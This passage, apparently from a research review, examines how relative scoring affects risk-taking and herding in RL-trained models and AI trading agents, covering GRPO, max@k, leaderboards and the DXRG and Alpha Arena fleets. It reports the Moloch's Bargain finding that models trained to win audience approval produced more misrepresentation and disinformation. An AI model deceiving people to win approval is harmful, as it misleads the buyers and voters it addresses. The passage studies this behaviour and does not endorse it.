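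Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each question counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and recommends dropping the division. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) works out what several methods maximize when rewards are 1 or 0. If p is the chance of a right answer, plain reinforcement learning maximizes the average of p, while GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of 2 × arcsin(√p). Rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its right answers, comes close to maximizing the average of log p. The table shows how much a small increase in p raises each method's objective.

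| Current chance of a right answer | Plain reinforcement learning | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.1 |

In all three methods, the objective always increases with the chance of a right answer, so none of them rewards gambling on a single question. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the more complicated objectives to the plain one.

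When rewards can take more than two values, dividing by the standard deviation can even make a model too cautious. Suppose one kind of answer always scores 1, and another kind, a gamble, scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has twice the average reward. In a group with two answers of each kind, both gambles fail 64 percent of the time, and each gets an advantage of −1. If only one succeeds, its high score increases the standard deviation, so the two gambles together gain only about +1. Averaged over all outcomes, their combined advantage is −0.9, so training moves the model towards the safe answer. Without the division, it would move towards the gamble. In large groups the problem disappears, because one lucky answer hardly affects the standard deviation.

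### Training on the best of several attempts

Comparison rewards risk when only the best result counts. Suppose one model always scores 0.5, and another scores 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both average 0.5, but the second has a higher expected best score over several answers. Parmas and colleagues' method can train a model to favor steady results, variable results, or neither. It sorts a group's rewards from lowest to highest and gives each rank a weight. The table shows three sets of weights applied to groups of eight answers.

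| What training rewards | Always 0.5 | 0 or 1 with equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best of eight | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| Worst of eight | 0.5 | 0.004 |

Rewarding the best of several answers makes sense if users will also generate several and keep the best, as they can when a program checks computer code or proofs. This objective is called max@k, where k is the number of answers, or pass@k if answers are simply right or wrong.

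Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, show that max@k, which counts only the best of k attempts, can reward variety as well as risk. In their example, a safe action almost always scores 0.5, and a risky one scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With one attempt, the safe action is better. With two, the best result averages about 0.5 if both are safe, 0.44 if both are risky, and 0.625 if there is one of each. By the same arithmetic, the best plan for eight attempts is one safe and seven risky, which averages 0.93.

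The order of the attempts also matters. The best plan is to play safe first and gamble only if that succeeds, because the first result then protects against a failed gamble. If the safe attempt fails, the agent should play safe again. In the contests discussed earlier, by contrast, the agents that were behind gambled.

Rewarding the best of k results makes learning harder. Poiani and colleagues prove that it can take k times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning, because a rare high reward matters a lot and is hard to estimate. A simple version of the method gives all k answers the group's best reward, and *RSPO* (risk-seeking policy optimization, 2025) points out that one good answer then reinforces the others however bad they are. In Parmas and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, rewarding the average of the top few answers led to a better pass@k than rewarding only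 the top one.

### Why a trained model's answers become more alike

Ordinary training can reduce the variety that helps when a model has several attempts. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses cases where the best of many answers gets worse after such training. Suppose one model has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. They do equally well with one attempt, but with eight attempts the first solves 99.6 percent of the problems on average and the second still solves half.

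*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the loss of variety under GRPO to a feedback loop. Every correct answer to a question gets the same advantage, but the model produces some of them more often. If it gives one correct answer 40 percent of the time and another 20 percent, the first receives twice as much reinforcement and becomes more common still. In a small test with three correct answers, one came to dominate even when all three started equally likely. The overall share of correct answers stayed high, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

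*ROAM-GRPO* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematical reasoning, where a model settles on the methods it discovered first. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) shows that image generators are also affected, producing nearly identical characters from similar angles. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) finds that images become more alike even when a standard measure of the model's randomness stays constant.

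Comparison with the group's average doesn't cause this feedback loop. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so plain rewards of 1 for every right answer would, on average, reinforce the more common answer in the same proportion. The loss of variety isn't inevitable either. In a test in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), a model chose among 100 actions, and training rewarded two separate groups of them. GRPO kept both groups in use whenever it included a penalty for drifting from the original model. That task was far simpler than writing a proof, so the penalty may not preserve variety as well in practice.

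When many agents run on the same model, a loss of variety in its answers increases shared-source correlation.

Researchers have proposed both risk-seeking and risk-averse training as remedies. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a risk-seeking objective to encourage exploration, whereas *RiskPO* (2025) reports that risk-averse updates keep a model from becoming overconfident too early. These results may be compatible, because "risk" here refers to which rewards the training emphasizes. Giving the best results more weight encourages a model to look for rare successes, while giving the worst more weight focuses training on questions the model keeps getting wrong.

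### Populations, self-play and leagues

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains many models at once with different settings. From time to time, it replaces the weakest models with copies of the strongest and slightly changes the copies' settings. In one common version, copies of the top fifth replace the bottom fifth.

Winner-take-all selection can favor gamblers because the best performer's copies take over the whole group. Suppose instead that copies of the top fifth replace the bottom fifth in a large population, where half the models play safe and half gamble. Both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but the gamblers' scores vary twice as much. Gamblers then make up about 70 percent of both the top and bottom fifths, so they gain as many copies as they lose and their share of the population doesn't change. Risk-taking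 gains an advantage when the developer finally picks the single best model and discards the rest. Averaging each model's score over 100 independent games instead of using one game reduces this advantage, because it cuts the typical variation due to luck to a tenth.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself, and its reward is usually a win or a loss. The reward is therefore itself a comparison with the opponent, whose choices directly affect the result. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned to maximize its chance of winning rather than its winning margin, so when it was ahead it often gave up points to make the win safer. This fits contest theory's prediction that a leader plays safe.

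An agent that trains only against its latest copy can keep beating its previous version without becoming stronger overall. In rock-paper-scissors, if one version always plays rock, the next learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and then the cycle returns to rock.

League training addresses this by keeping older and specialized opponents. Vinyals and colleagues used it for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level in the video game *StarCraft II* in 2019. Some agents in the league, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. The main agents played more often against opponents that tended to beat them.

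An exploiter can therefore change what a main agent does by exposing a weakness, even if the exploiter is a worse player overall and has no better information. This influence doesn't produce herding, because the main agent learns to counter the exploiter's strategy rather than copy it.

### Choosing the best private variant for a leaderboard

Developers also select the best of several attempts when they test many versions of a model and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, as the Arena site was then known. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

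Selecting the highest score favors luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If a developer tested 27 identical variants with that margin of error, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

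The researchers' simulations suggest larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent, with an increase of about 100 points from ten variants and one of about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after its release.

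New votes can correct for luck, but real differences between variants remain. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Nine other models ranked between them, although the two versions' margins of error overlapped. A developer who can test privately has a reason to try very different variants, because a bad score does little harm if nobody sees it. This encourages developers to take risks in what they build, whether or not the models themselves take risks.

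### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The model then trained on the message most of them preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

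The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's. El and Zou used GPT-4o to detect misleading content.

| Task and model | Win rate | Type of misleading content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
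| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts also increased in both models. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

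The widely quoted headline figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14 percent rise, from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 out of 1,024, could also be chance. The increase in Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation, from about 17 to 49, is much more convincing.

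The experiment also can't show that competition caused the increase. Both messages in each training comparison came from the same model, so the model learned from the better of its own two attempts, not from beating a rival. Training it on the audience's separate ratings of single messages might have had the same effect, but El and Zou didn't test this.

The increase in misleading content also isn't risk-taking in the sense of larger positions or more variable results, neither of which El and Zou measured. A false claim would be a gamble if customers sometimes discovered it and punished the seller. But the simulated customers saw only the two pitches and couldn't check them against the product description, so false claims carried no risk for the model.

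## Deployed agents: trading fleets, contests and forecasting tournaments

Companies have let thousands of AI agents trade in live markets, some with real money. The agents often traded the same assets at the same time, and many took large risks. We can't conclude from these trading records that relative scoring was the cause, because in the largest fleets each agent's result was its own profit or loss, and the operators didn't also run the same agents under a different scoring rule for comparison.

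### A rush into one token

The largest record comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), which builds trading agents and wrote the papers about its own systems. From February 26 to March 18, 2026, it ran the DX Terminal Pro tournament. Users put the cryptocurrency ETH into 3,505 accounts, called vaults, each controlled by an agent running on the model Qwen3-235B. About every five minutes, the agent chose to buy, sell or do nothing. It could trade 12 memecoins, tokens whose value depends on little except their popularity. Only agents could trade, and each trade cost 2.3 percent in fees.

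On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults (45 percent) bought a token called FEET within one hour, and agents placed 441 purchases in the peak minute. This was far from normal trading. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports about 300,000 blockchain actions in the whole tournament, or roughly one per vault every six hours.

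*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, DXRG's September 2026 record, reports that 82 of the token's 908 launch-day buyers still held it when the researchers checked, and that 89 percent of those 82 were losing money. The other buyers had already sold, perhaps at better prices.

DXRG's other evidence of herding is weaker than it looks. It counted 3,878 sell cascades, in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. But 300,000 actions in 21 days is about 100 every ten minutes. If half of these were sales, five equally popular tokens would each have about ten sales in an average ten minutes, even without herding. The largest cascade is better evidence. Agents sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a typical gap of 9.5 seconds between sales, while the whole market averaged one sale every 12 seconds under the same assumption.

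The average overlap between two vaults' portfolios also rose during the tournament, from 0.304 to 0.473. Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of tokens both vaults hold divided by the number at least one holds. However, the tournament kept eliminating tokens, which by itself raises the overlap. If two vaults each pick four tokens at random, their average overlap is about 0.22 with 12 tokens to choose from and 0.52 with six.

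DXRG also reports that 92.9 percent of trades fell within a five-minute window in which at least one agent bought the token and at least one sold it. This figure is not evidence against herding either, because a window with 400 purchases and a single sale would qualify.

### What the vaults earned

At intervals, the tournament eliminated the token with the lowest total market value and used the money in that token's trading pool to buy the leading token. Holders of the eliminated token received some of the leading token as compensation. The tournament did not eliminate vaults. Users kept whatever their vaults earned, and DXRG (2026) told them they could withdraw their money at any time.

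This is absolute scoring, because a vault that gained 10 percent kept its 10 percent whether the others gained 5 percent or 50. The vaults affected one another's results through prices, since they traded in a closed market where one vault's gain was largely another's loss. But nobody subtracted the average vault's result from any vault's score.

The elimination rule also gave agents a reason to hold the same tokens, regardless of whether their results were compared. Agents' purchases decided which token led and which came last, and the leading token gained from every elimination, so an agent could profit by guessing which token the others would buy. The compensation weakened this incentive because holders of the losing token lost less than its price alone would indicate.

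MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) describes two other features that added some competition, a public leaderboard of agents and a bonus of up to 75 million tokens for participants. Trading volume determined 80 percent of each participant's share, and time active and retention determined 10 percent each. If the pool was fixed, more trading by one vault left less for the others. The bonus thus rewarded relative activity rather than relative performance. It gave users who knew about it a reason to make their agents trade more, but not to make them earn higher returns than the others. The review isn't fully reliable. It lists 16 tokens where Barton and colleagues count 12, and its figure of 36,000 agents for the tournament is about the number in DXRG's earlier play-money simulation.

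The prompt that Barton and colleagues describe gave each agent market data, its vault's holdings and recent decisions, and its user's instructions, but no vault rankings or rivals' returns. Any competitive goal therefore had to come from users, some of whom told their agents to outperform or pick winners. Users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, ended in profit 4.2 times as often. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a competitive goal, because the two groups of users probably differed in other ways. DXRG could learn more by checking whether agents told to outperform also took larger positions.

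### Why the vaults traded alike

All the vaults ran the same model with the same prompt template and saw the same market data, including each token's recent price changes, trading volume, number of holders and net purchases. Every purchase of FEET therefore made the token look more active to the agents that acted next, so they could imitate earlier buyers without seeing any individual vault. Barton and colleagues don't single out one cause of the cascades, but think the shared model, prompt and data probably amplified them.

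In a test before the launch, a shared prompt led agents to make the same mistake. When the tournament was about to eliminate a token called DOGPANTS, its price crashed, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Many would have done better to hold the token and collect the compensation. The prompt had described the crash before the payout, and the agents took the crash as a sign that their investment had failed. After DXRG rewrote the prompt to explain the payout first, the share of their capital that agents invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 percent.

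The order of sentences in the prompt affected agents' explanations, even when the wording stayed the same. When the sentence about the 2.3 percent fee was in the eighth paragraph, agents mentioned the fee in 3 percent of their explanations. When DXRG moved the sentence to the first paragraph, they mentioned it in 74 percent.

Using different models would not have removed every shared bias. In a separate test, MEMEbench, DXRG took real trading scenarios and rotated 383 names among the tokens, so the same market data appeared under different names. Models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when they justified the choice with market data. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen all showed similar patterns. In a contest, agents using these four models could therefore rush into a token named after an animal, even if none had copied another or knew anything useful about the token.

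Agents running on the same model don't necessarily make the same trade, though. DXRG later gave models captured trading situations, removed the option of doing nothing, and repeated each situation three times. Across the repeats, two newer Qwen models changed their choice of asset or direction in 90 to 95 percent of the situations, compared with 35 percent for Claude Fable 5. If the tournament's older Qwen model was as changeable, a shared model alone would not explain the rush into FEET, and something in the market data or the prompt must have favored that token strongly enough to overcome the randomness.

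DXRG could find out what caused the rush into FEET, because it stored the full prompt behind each decision. It could rerun the decisions from that hour with the token's price and volume frozen at their earlier levels. If far fewer agents bought FEET, they had been reacting to other agents' purchases. It could then add a sentence to the prompts telling each agent that its score depends on its lead over the average vault, and measure how purchases and position sizes changed. Ren and colleagues' survey of trading agents lists ten kinds of record that a reviewer would need to reconstruct a decision. Of these, studies least often provide a rerun on identical inputs.

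### Users set the risk in a later fleet

From June 2026, DXRG ran a second fleet on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Users created more than 500 agents, of which about 100 were active at a time. Most traded with $10,000 of play money at live prices, and nearly all the active ones ran on the same Qwen model. Agents could use leverage, so a $1,000 stake at 5x leverage controlled a $5,000 position.

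These agents chose the same leverage in calm and turbulent markets. DXRG sorted 6,400 completed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had moved in the previous 24 hours. The table shows three of the groups. Liquidation means the exchange forcibly closed a position because losses had used up too much of the stake.

| Group | Typical hourly price swing | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated | Median return |
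|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Third calmest | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Most volatile | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Prices in the most volatile group swung 5.7 times as much as those in the calmest. An investor in the known-return game who expected the same gain from both would hold about 1/32 as much of the volatile asset as of the calm one, but the agents typically held more of it.

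The agents' leverage depended largely on a slider that users set to a risk tolerance from 1 to 5. Each step up raised leverage by an average of 0.425. When users named a leverage in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely. Constant differences between agents accounted for 60 percent of the variation in leverage.

The liquidations were also concentrated among agents that combined a momentum strategy, which buys what has been rising, with the highest setting for trading frequency. These agents held about 11 percent of the positions but had 62 percent of the liquidations. Roughly 18 percent of their positions were liquidated, against 1.4 percent for the rest of the fleet. Agents with the same strategy and a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. Relative scoring could still affect risk through the users, because a user who wanted to climb a leaderboard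 might choose the riskier settings. DXRG would have to compare users who face different rewards to detect this, since a user's reason for choosing a setting can't be determined from the agents' trades alone.

The agents' positions, relative to their accounts, were more than four times as large as those of a sample of ordinary human traders on the same exchange. The agents also bet on rising prices in 78 percent of their trades, compared with 60 percent for the human traders. These differences can't be attributed to the scoring rule, because the human traders also differed from the agents in almost every other way and were trading with their own money.

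A display that ranked assets rather than agents also influenced what the agents bought. It showed each agent the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded assets. These nine assets accounted for 46.5 percent of new positions, compared with the 8.9 percent expected from random choice. Some of this preference may have had nothing to do with the display, since large price moves attract momentum traders anyway. To isolate the display's effect, DXRG compared the third-biggest gainer, which was listed, with the fourth, which wasn't. The two were in similar market conditions, so the display itself explains the 1.75-fold gap mentioned earlier.

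A list like this makes agents' choices more alike even if the agents never react to one another. Suppose two agents each independently choose one of 100 assets. If all the assets are equally likely, the agents pick the same one 1 percent of the time. If each agent instead has a 46.5 percent chance of choosing from the nine listed assets, they match 2.7 percent of the time. Changing the scoring rule would not remove this source of similarity, but showing different agents different lists would reduce it.

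### Following the crowd and following the best

Both DXRG fleets bought assets that had just risen, and this didn't improve their returns. In the tournament, only agents could trade, so a rising price meant other agents had been buying. DXRG examined 4,096 tournament purchases and sales. For each percentage point the price had already moved in the agent's favored direction over the previous four hours, the later return was about 0.04 percentage points lower. The effect is small, but it goes against the idea that early buyers knew something worth copying.

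Past success was also a poor guide. In the second fleet, the correlation between agents' ranks in one period and their ranks in the next was 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. The current leader was ahead by luck, so an agent had no reason to expect better results from copying it.

This doesn't show that agents would ignore a well-informed rival, because neither fleet contained an agent known to be well informed. The tournament agents all had the same market data, and their only private information was whatever their users had put in the instructions.

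### Alpha Arena: large positions and short contests

Alpha Arena is a better place to look for differences in risk-taking because it ran different models instead of thousands of copies of one. In the first season, each model's only goal was its own profit. Nof1 also gave each model its Sharpe ratio to discourage reckless trading. A sample prompt published by Nof1 includes the model's own account and market prices but no information about rivals.

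The models still chose very different position sizes. Qwen3 Max consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of those taken by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did the same in trial runs before the contest. These differences can't be a response to relative scoring, since all the models had the same absolute goal. Qwen3 Max also reported the highest confidence in its trades and GPT-5 the lowest, but confidence appeared unrelated to performance. An observer would therefore have had no good reason to assume that the boldest and most confident model was the best informed.

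Some of the risk that spectators saw came from the instructions given to the models. In early trials, the models made many small trades and lost most of their gains to fees. To reduce these costs, the organizer, Nof1, added leverage and encouraged fewer, larger positions.

With so much leverage, a single trade could change the standings. On October 19, 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 in its account. The model then bought bitcoin at 20 times leverage. Less than 16 hours later, the account had reached $12,296. Bitcoin had risen only 2.6 percent during the trade, but the trade produced 86 percent of the account's increase. By then the model's positions totaled about $91,000, more than seven times the value of its account. If all three of its coins had fallen by 2.6 percent, it would have lost almost a fifth of its money.

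The next round, Season 1.5, opened on November 19, 2025 and gave each model a separate account in each of its four contests. One contest emphasized preserving capital and another allowed maximum leverage. The other two were a baseline and a contest called situational awareness, in which models could see their rivals. Comparing these two could show whether a visible ranking leads the same model to take larger positions.

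That can't be determined from the published standings, which list account values but not leverage or position sizes. The standings also changed quickly. Aigazine, a news site, reported that Grok 4.20's gain in the contest with visible rivals had nearly tripled in ten days. It later reported that the winning Grok account finished with $16,171 and that Grok's other accounts came fourth, fifth and seventh. Since Grok did well under several sets of instructions, its success is weak evidence about the effect of seeing rivals.

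DXRG's results show how much chance can affect an agent's performance. In its second fleet, identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart. In another test, an agent gained $21, while an otherwise identical one with its schedule shifted by 15 minutes lost $88. The fleet's conditions differed from Alpha Arena's, but the same problem arises whenever each model gets only one short run.

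Position sizes would be more informative than account values, because the model chooses them directly, but eight models is a small sample. If seeing a rank had no effect and each model were equally likely to raise or lower its leverage, all eight would move in the same direction less than 1 percent of the time, and at least seven would do so 7 percent of the time. Only a nearly unanimous shift would therefore be convincing. Correlations between the models' trades are even harder to interpret, because Nof1 saw them change between runs.

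Struct lists a betting market for spectators that paid out only on the model that finished Season 1.5 with the largest account. The models had no share in those bets.

### Forecasting bots and peer scores

Forecasting tournaments come closer to true relative-performance scoring. Metaculus, a site where people and AI programs estimate the chances of future events, uses a peer score that compares each forecaster with the others:

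peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln q)

Here p is the probability a bot gave to the actual outcome, the q's are the probabilities the other forecasters gave to it, and ln is the natural logarithm. This is the subtraction rule from the investment games with a competition weight of 1, except that the average excludes the bot.

Suppose a bot estimates that an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, while its three rivals forecast 70, 60 and 50 percent. The table shows the bot's expected results from three possible forecasts if its estimate is right.

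| Bot's forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +16 | −27 | 7.8 |
| 80% | +30 | −67 | 10.3 |
| 90% | +41 | −136 | 5.9 |

The honest forecast has the highest average score. The bot's own forecast doesn't affect the amount the rule subtracts, so the subtraction doesn't change which forecast is best. The same is true when training subtracts a group's average reward. If a bot's only goal is a high average score, exaggerating or copying doesn't help it.

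That changes if the bot cares about something other than its average score. A bot that dislikes large swings could move to 70 percent, closer to its rivals, which would lower its average score by 2.5 points but make its possible loss much smaller. A bot that needs a very high total to win a top prize could forecast 90 percent, because that earns 12 more points if the event happens. Theory predicts that forecasters who compete for rank will exaggerate in the same way. A tournament's effect on risk-taking therefore depends on both its scoring formula and how it turns scores into prizes.

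Peer scores can't show whether weaker bots follow stronger ones or merely share a source with them, but an organizer can test this by controlling when bots see each other's forecasts. If bots first submit forecasts without seeing any others, they can't copy each other, so any similarity must come from shared sources or from guesses about what the others will forecast. If the organizer then shows the strongest bot's forecast to a randomly chosen half of the other bots, the difference between the two halves' revisions measures how much the bots follow it.

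## Where the investment model's assumptions fail for AI agents

Peer scores subtract the group's average, as the investment model does, but this gives a bot that maximizes only its average score no reason to change its forecast. The investors in Deng and colleagues' model behave differently because they dislike swings in their scores. AI agents may not share that dislike, and the model's other assumptions often fail for them too.

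| What the investment model assumes | What AI agents often have | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores without limits, and a stable dislike of swings | Capped or averaged scores, and changeable attitudes to risk | Comparison may add no risk |
| Positions of any size | Limits on leverage | Positions bunch near the limit |
| One risky option that everyone shares | Many options, with different agents knowing different ones | No single leader |
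| Agents don't affect the option's return | Crowding, or gains that feed on themselves | Extra risk-taking shrinks or explodes |
| Known rivals | Rivals with unknown aims and beliefs | Agents can offset only what they can predict |
| Separate beliefs and exact updating | Shared models and rough updating | Errors don't cancel out |

### Capped and averaged scores

Many AI scores have an upper limit, unlike an investor's wealth. Suppose an agent has 95 points on a scale capped at 100 and can take a gamble that adds or subtracts 10 with equal chance. It ends with 85 or 100, an average of 92.5, so the cap alone discourages risk near the top. A floor encourages risk near the bottom. If an agent with 5 points takes the same gamble on a scale that stops at 0, it ends with 15 or 0, an average of 7.5.

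Comparison with rivals can lead an agent to gamble even when the cap on scores makes the gamble lose points on average. Suppose everyone in a large group has 95 points, and all of an agent's rivals bet on the same coin toss, which leaves them with either 100 points or 85. Suppose also that the competition weight is 1, so only the agent's difference from the group average counts. If the agent stays out, it finishes either 5 points behind the average or 10 ahead. If it joins, it always finishes level. Staying out gains 2.5 points on average, but an agent with exponential utility and a risk tolerance below about 10.4 prefers to finish level. The whole group could therefore keep gambling and lower its average score from 95 to 92.5, even though no agent would have a reason to gamble if the others didn't.

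Averaging also lets an agent accept much more risk in each round. If its final score is the average of 100 independent rounds, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. With exponential utility, a risk tolerance of 45 for the average is equivalent to 4,500 for a single round. Such an agent would probably take the largest position allowed even if it were not compared with others, so comparison could not increase its position further. Converting results to ranks also changes the incentives, from those of the investment model to those of a prize contest.

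### Attitudes to risk that depend on the prompt

In the race experiments, a one-sentence persona changed language models' risk-taking far more than the models' rank did. The investment model assumes that risk tolerance is a fixed trait, but for AI agents it may therefore depend on the prompt.

The form of an agent's risk tolerance matters as much as its level. When risk tolerance is proportional to wealth and agents compare results by ratio, Lacker and Zariphopoulou find that a risk-tolerant, competitive agent may bet against an asset that it knows has a positive expected return. Suppose a large group has an average relative risk tolerance of 2 and an average competition weight of 0.2, and the two traits are unrelated. By their formula, an agent with a competition weight of 1 and a risk tolerance of 0.5 invests 1.33 units of μ/σ², while one with the same weight and a risk tolerance of 5 invests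 −1.67 units. The second agent accepts a volatile relative result to beat its rivals when the price falls.

An experimenter could test which version better describes an AI agent by giving it accounts of different sizes under absolute scoring. Exponential utility is a reasonable description if the agent invests the same dollar amount each time, while the ratio version fits better if it invests the same share of each account. If its choices change with the wording of the prompt, neither version can predict how it will respond to being scored against other agents.

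### Limits on position size

When agents have equal competition weights in the basic game, comparison adds the same amount to every position, so the dollar gaps between positions don't change. A limit on positions changes this result. The table uses the three risk tolerances from the earlier example, a common competition weight of 0.5 and a limit of 5, with positions in units of μ/σ².

| Risk tolerance | Position alone | With comparison, no limit | With comparison and a limit of 5 |
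|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5.33 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.33 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.33 | 5 |

The gap between the largest and smallest positions falls from 3 to 0.6, because comparison raises the cautious agents' positions while the boldest agent is already at the limit. An observer could mistake this narrowing for imitation. Trading agents commonly face such limits, since exchanges and operators cap leverage.

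### Many options and no single leader

In Deng and colleagues' simulation, all the agents estimate the same hidden return rate, so their priors can be ranked by accuracy. Real tasks have many unknowns, and different agents may know about different ones.

Suppose two agents can invest in two independent options, each with σ² = 1. Both agents have a risk tolerance of 1 and a competition weight of 0.5. Agent A expects the first option to return 1 and the second to return 0, and agent B expects the reverse.

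| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| A with comparison | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B with comparison | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each agent draws the other toward its own specialty, so neither is the leader. The scoring rule still causes herding, since the correlation between the two agents' results rises from 0 to 0.6. If A's beliefs are correct and B's are wrong, the positions stay the same, so A puts 0.5 into an option it correctly considers worthless and B puts 0.5 into the good one.

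Agents that choose what to learn may become specialists. *Information Acquisition and Portfolio Under-Diversification* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, 2005) models investors who decide which assets to study before they invest. Learning has economies of scale, so investors concentrate on a group of closely related assets, which then seem less risky and more attractive to hold. García and Strobl found that investors who care about relative wealth may instead all seek the same information. Whether AI agents specialize or seek the same information probably depends on their tools and data, since copies of one model that receive the same data have little to specialize in.

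The result changes again if each agent can use only its own option. As in the known-return game, comparison has no effect in a large group of agents whose options are unrelated, so an agent can't lead the others through the scoring rule, however much it knows.

In a small group, comparison still somewhat affects such agents because the average includes each agent's own result. With two agents and a competition weight of 0.5, an extra dollar raises an agent's score by only 75 cents. Its score varies less than its wealth, so it invests a third more than it would alone. With 100 agents, the increase is only 0.5 percent.

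When the specialists' options are related, an agent's best behavior also depends on markets it never enters. In Basak and Makarov's game between two specialized managers, one manager's strategy initially suits a client perfectly. If the average return or volatility of that manager's stock later changes, competition makes the manager's response wrong for the client. The client loses just as much if the same change affects the rival's stock, which the client's manager doesn't invest in. Basak and Makarov estimate that losses from changes in stocks or managers can exceed 5 percent of the client's wealth. The owner of a specialized AI agent scored against a rival could face the same problem, and might have to adjust the agent whenever the rival's task changed.

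### When agents' choices change the return

The investment model also assumes that agents can invest any amount without affecting the return. This assumption fails when agents crowd into the same investment, and comparing their performance then increases their positions in a second way.

Suppose an option earns 10 percent, minus 1 percentage point for every $10 that agents invest in it. Two agents care only about their average score.

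| Competition weight θ | Total invested | Return | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $67 | 3.3% | $2.22 |
| 0.5 | $75 | 2.5% | $1.88 |
| 1 | $100 | 0% | $0 |

A single agent would invest $50 and earn $2.50. Two agents would together invest more than $50 even without relative scoring, because neither accounts for how its investment lowers the other's return. Relative scoring rewards an agent for lowering its rival's profit, so it can increase investment even among agents that are indifferent to risk, which doesn't happen in the original model.

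Whether a competitor causes harm depends on what it trades. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2024), in *Can competition increase profits in factor investing?*, study funds that choose stocks by company characteristics and whose trades move prices. They estimate that about $16 billion can be invested in a strategy based on companies' asset growth before trading costs eliminate its profits. A single investor would invest about half that amount. As more investors adopt the strategy, their total investment approaches $16 billion and their profits approach zero.

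Competitors that use a different characteristic have the opposite effect, because the two groups' trades partly cancel out and move prices less. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that ten investors who trade on profitability would raise the first strategy's capacity by 68 percent and its maximum profit by 143 percent. No investor in their model is scored relative to others, so these effects come from trading alone. These results suggest that AI traders with different specialties could suffer much less from crowding than traders who all use the same signal.

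Bäuerle and Göll (2023), in *Nash equilibria for relative investors with (non)linear price impact*, combine relative scoring with investors who affect the return. In their model, the return rate is μ + α × the average position. A negative α means crowding, and a positive α means that investment raises the return. For a large group of identical agents, their equilibrium simplifies to

position = δ × μ / ((1 − θ) × σ² − δ × α)

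The table shows the positions when δ, μ and σ² are all 1.

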